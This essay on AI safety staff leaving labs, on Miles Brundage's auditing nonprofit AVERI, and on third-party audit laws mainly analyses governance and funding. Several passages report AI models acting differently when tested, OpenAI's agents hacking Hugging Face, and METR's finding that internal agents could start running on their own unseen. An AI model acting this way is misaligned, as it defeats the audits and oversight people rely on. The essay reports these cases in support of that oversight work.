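If enough cautious people leave a lab, those who remain may take more risks. OpenAI had already lost many such people before Brundage left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people working on AGI safety, only about 16 were left by August. By his estimate, then, OpenAI lost nearly half the group within months. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout.

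On 28 January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a forum post called "Ten people on the inside". He imagined a reckless company with about ten employees who worry seriously about losing control of AI, and argued that even so few could do useful things, such as adding safety measures that require few resources. A reader asked whether this meant fewer safety staff should quit in protest.

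Shlegeris replied that he had talked to many people who left because they thought their company wasn't cautious enough, but he wouldn't usually call it protest. Most hadn't criticised the company publicly. They had found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He usually advised such people to stay if the company had very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where plenty of others would try to put reasonable safety techniques in place, so one more person would make less difference.

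Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, estimated in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies* that perhaps one or two people had quit a leading lab in protest, and thought none of them had seen staying as a real option. He also thought Shlegeris greatly overestimated how much influence safety staff would have at a reckless company. Shlegeris replied that many more than two people had left because they thought their companies were reckless. Both claims can be true, since a person can leave for that reason without doing so in protest.

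In another reply, a commenter who appears to be Oliver Habryka, head of the forum LessWrong, counted around six people who had publicly criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, and listed Brundage among those who had left with a big public message. Hatfield-Dodds objected that Brundage's stated reasons didn't include safety policies. Habryka conceded this but said Brundage had since written a lot of harsh words about OpenAI on his blog, which made the connection clear to him. He admitted this was partly "tea-leaf reading".

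Hatfield-Dodds was right about the essay. Brundage wrote that companies wouldn't necessarily give safety the attention it deserved, but he said this wasn't specifically about OpenAI, and he praised its growing investment in safety culture. His later criticism may show what he had come to think by 2025, but it can't establish why he left in 2024.

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI a few weeks after Brundage. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes his resignation message, in which he wrote that unanswered questions about the past year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He later explained in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* that he had left partly because he found OpenAI's leadership untrustworthy, and that bad safety policies were not a significant factor. Good policies wouldn't have been enough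 to keep Ngo at OpenAI, though they might keep someone with Brundage's worries about a lab's safety.

Hatfield-Dodds's broader point was that the people who quit may have expected to be more effective elsewhere, or stopped trusting the lab, but this doesn't show that fewer people should quit. This seems right. The relevant comparison is between what a person can do inside and what they can do outside with the same effort. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company and exposed the practice by giving the details to a journalist, which he could hardly have done by staying. Shlegeris's advice to stay is strongest for someone in nearly the opposite position, such as an engineer who is the only person maintaining a lab's safety monitoring.

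Brundage's case is closer to Kokotajlo's than to the engineer's, because most of the work he wanted to do was public. But someone in the same job who mainly wanted to influence OpenAI's next release would have had good reason to stay.

Staff have continued to resign publicly, and not only from OpenAI. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to go public, and their executives were arguing that safety and capability didn't inherently conflict. Employing many safety staff, Shlegeris's reason for exempting Anthropic, evidently doesn't prevent some of them from losing confidence in the company.

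### What Brundage did with the freedom to publish

Brundage soon used his new freedom to publish. Between mid-January and mid-June 2025, he posted 12 items on his blog, including a podcast appearance and the announcement of an article he had written with Grace Werner. Subjects included the EU's draft code of practice for AI models, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the theft of AI systems. In February, he wrote an "emergency" post from a Paris airport about US Vice President JD Vance's recent speech at an AI summit. A company that reviews its staff's writing from many angles would probably have taken longer to approve the post. The April article with Werner argued for balancing competition with cooperation because no country could monopolise AGI.

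The posts support his claim that he could share his views faster outside, though they don't show that policymakers paid more attention to those views. He still had to choose what to work on, and in February he listed five very important topics that he wouldn't work on that year but hoped others would. By May he was arguing that AI policy should pay more attention to companies' overall safety and security practices, not just the properties of individual AI systems.

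## AVERI as a test of independent work

In February 2025, Brundage set aside five topics in *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*: helping people grasp how serious and urgent AI is, building rules and infrastructure for AI agents, dealing with job losses, finding a US-EU deal over the EU's AI Act, and teaching people to use AI well. He wrote that deciding what not to focus on had been the hardest part of planning his life after OpenAI. He thought his skills and knowledge suited other problems better.

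Brundage gave a lot of weight to personal fit in this decision. He thought that a lack of urgency might be the biggest obstacle to progress on AI safety and policy, and four months earlier he had planned to help persuade policymakers that the situation was urgent. Someone choosing by importance alone would probably have chosen that topic. He didn't explain how he judged his own fit, which makes his example harder to follow. He made the decision for only one year, and he expected to keep doing some work on the EU law.

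That year he cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that launched publicly on 15 January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage called it the culmination of 14 years of learning and thinking about AI policy. He and others had proposed third-party auditing in an earlier paper and connected it to the danger of an AI race. Competitors who can trust each other to follow the same standards don't have to worry that a rival will get ahead by cutting corners. His time at OpenAI gave him another reason to support auditing. In Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he told Fortune that nobody forces the labs to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules".

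### What AVERI promotes

AVERI set out its proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 48 authors. Outside experts would use confidential information to verify a lab's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including systems that only its staff use, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

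The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 is roughly the best of current practice, with some outside testing but limited access, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced labs, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which would make their findings reliable enough to support international treaties.

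Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discussed deception in April on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, including the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them. AI systems may do something similar even if the lab is honest. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, had found that models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give lab employees more cautious answers. An auditor who tests only a finished model could therefore get a misleading result even if nobody tried to cheat.

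Brundage made AVERI a think tank because he wanted to shape how auditing develops, and he told Kahn he wasn't trying to win big companies as customers. He expected accounting firms, testing laboratories and startups to do most of the audits. AVERI would run a few pilots to show what is possible, work on standards, and press for policies that give labs a reason to accept audits. One advantage Brundage didn't mention is that a think tank has no audit sales to protect, whereas a firm that sells audits to labs might lose business by demanding stricter ones.

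### Who pays for AVERI

When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered his next project funding, API credits (free use of its models) and early access to new models, without asking to review his work before publication. Even so, people could have pointed out that OpenAI was funding any criticism he published.

AVERI found most of its support elsewhere. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. The donors included the nonprofits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Brundage wrote that no donor provided a majority of the money. That is reassuring, but he didn't publish the amounts, and a donor can have a lot of influence by giving much less than half.

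The launch post lists no frontier lab among the donors, but Brundage did not promise there to refuse their money. When someone asked him on X in August 2026 whether Google DeepMind had paid AVERI for testing one of its models, he replied that AVERI had taken no compensation and pointed to its policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of a January interview, also reports that AVERI takes no cash from the labs, though it accepts API credits.

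This is stricter than the rules at some comparable nonprofits. FAR.AI, which studies AI safety, allows for-profit AI developers to provide up to 10% of its annual revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, according to *Our Funding*.

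The credits are a weaker point in the policy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered them by the launch, and MINT Research's later list adds Microsoft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used about $400,000 of credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its limit on text processed per minute, which ended up ten times higher. Such an auditor depends on the company it is investigating, even if no money changes hands. Offers from several competing labs reduce the risk for AVERI, because no single lab could cut off its supply, but they don't help when an auditor needs a particular lab's model.

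### Possible conflicts of interest

AVERI also accepts donations from current and former lab employees below executive level. Brundage described them to Kahn as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Their support is some evidence that insiders see a need for audits. But people who work at labs often own shares in them, so part of this money may come from the labs' success. AVERI could reduce this concern by publishing the total it receives from these donors.

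The AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI risks, is a more direct case. Two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that governments require frontier AI companies to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks when they sell to the public sector. That would increase demand for the donor's product. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer values audits because they check whether companies comply with standards it is writing. In the January interview, he argued that its incentives favour accurate assessment, presumably because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for it.

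This reply works for losses that the insurer covers, but less well for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for, or for harms to people who have no claim under the policy. AVERI disclosed the donation, and it doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but readers should look for support for compulsory insurance from people who don't sell insurance.

AVERI also needs the labs' cooperation, and a lab that disliked its criticism could refuse to take part in the next pilot. Brundage's main answer is to make audits depend less on the labs' goodwill. He hopes insurers, investors and business customers will demand audits, and he also supports legal requirements.

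Funding audits at scale is harder than funding a think tank. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. On X, Brundage suggested that the industry could pool its money, or that labs could pay for audits without choosing who does them. He was most confident that the field should settle on an explicit policy rather than drift into relying on labs' money under weak standards.

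### Competition for auditors

Few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge to audit a frontier lab, and Kahn notes that the labs often tempt them away with lucrative offers. Labs may even try to buy a whole organisation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, and OpenAI later chose it as one of its assessors.

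Brundage proposes "dream teams", which might combine staff from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm that tests systems by attacking them, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. This would help with the shortage of people who can do everything and let specialists contribute without leaving their current employers, but a lab could still hire the specialists one at a time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. By that standard, a team of four specialists would be far too small for a frontier lab.

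*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. These would make auditors more independent but could worsen the shortage, because former lab employees are among the people best able to tell when a company's account is incomplete. Brundage himself brings long experience at OpenAI to AVERI. A cooling-off period that kept people like him out of auditing for years would waste some of their knowledge of labs.

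Training more people is slower but avoids this problem. Brundage and Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, mentor newcomers through the training programme MATS. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* lists suggested projects, including writing rules on conflicts of interest and designing a body to oversee AI auditors. This gives people who want to work on auditing a way to start without first taking a job at a lab.

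AVERI's budget suggests that independent work of this kind is expensive. The $13 million goal comes to about $460,000 per staff member per year, including computing and all other costs. Brundage had a long record and many contacts when he raised the first $7.5 million, and a less prominent person leaving a lab is unlikely to raise as much.

### The pilot with Google DeepMind

AVERI's most concrete result by December 2026 was a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August. The pilot addressed a problem with outside testing. Evaluators who test a model through the developer's API have to send the developer their questions, and the developer could then train future models to do well on them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but labs almost never hand over their most valuable models.

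The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's operator. Google and AVERI first approved the code for the enclave. After the hardware confirmed it was running that code, the two sides sent in the encrypted model and questions. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The questions came from an unused part of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own questions.

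MINT Research describes several gaps between the design and what the partners achieved. AVERI accepted in advance that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Google's own services verified that the enclave was working properly, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. The encryption added little computing overhead, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of work.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in its family, which had been generally available since July 2025. Google DeepMind called it "frontier class", but *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "frontier" only for systems no more than a year behind the best, and Flash-Lite probably didn't qualify by August 2026. The pilot tested only one model's answers, while AVERI wants auditors to examine a whole company. The pilot is best seen as a demonstration of secure access, which future audits will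 need.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. This is reasonable for a trial of a method, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the test found anything worrying. Brundage had left OpenAI partly to publish more freely, but the public can't read the findings from AVERI's closest work with a lab. People who leave a lab still face a conflict between access and openness, because outsiders often have to accept confidentiality to get access.

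METR got further on both counts. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It then published its conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without humans knowing. This supports Brundage's belief that outsiders can do important work on unreleased systems. But someone who mainly wants to examine those systems might do better at METR than at a think tank like AVERI.

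### Audits in law and at the labs

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). AVERI had endorsed the bill. From January 2028, developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and publish a summary. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

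NetChoice (2026), a trade association, had opposed the bill, arguing that neither companies nor auditors could measure vague terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The objection is serious, and AVERI partly concedes it in its own plans. Its staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI helped found. Brundage called AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wanted a much more detailed "gold standard" to follow. If nobody writes one before 2028, auditors in Illinois may have to decide for themselves what counts as an unreasonable risk.

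Other states have begun to address who may audit AI. California passed laws to develop standards for auditors and to ban unregistered ones from auditing AI, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. These measures resemble AVERI's proposal for accrediting auditors, but that doesn't show that AVERI caused them.

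On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Six days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier labs, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would let a lab pay for an evaluation, but AVERI's funding policy would not.

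Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Neither company named AVERI as an evaluator, which fits AVERI's decision not to become an audit firm.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction matters because, as Chiodo told Krywko, auditors need access to people more than to documents.

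Evaluators who work inside a lab may also grow too close to it. Chiodo described auditors who get a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise their new friends. Brundage had found it hard to be impartial about OpenAI for much the same reason, and an auditor who spends months in a lab's offices could have the same difficulty even if someone else pays their salary. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

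In December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A lab could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor had checked anything.
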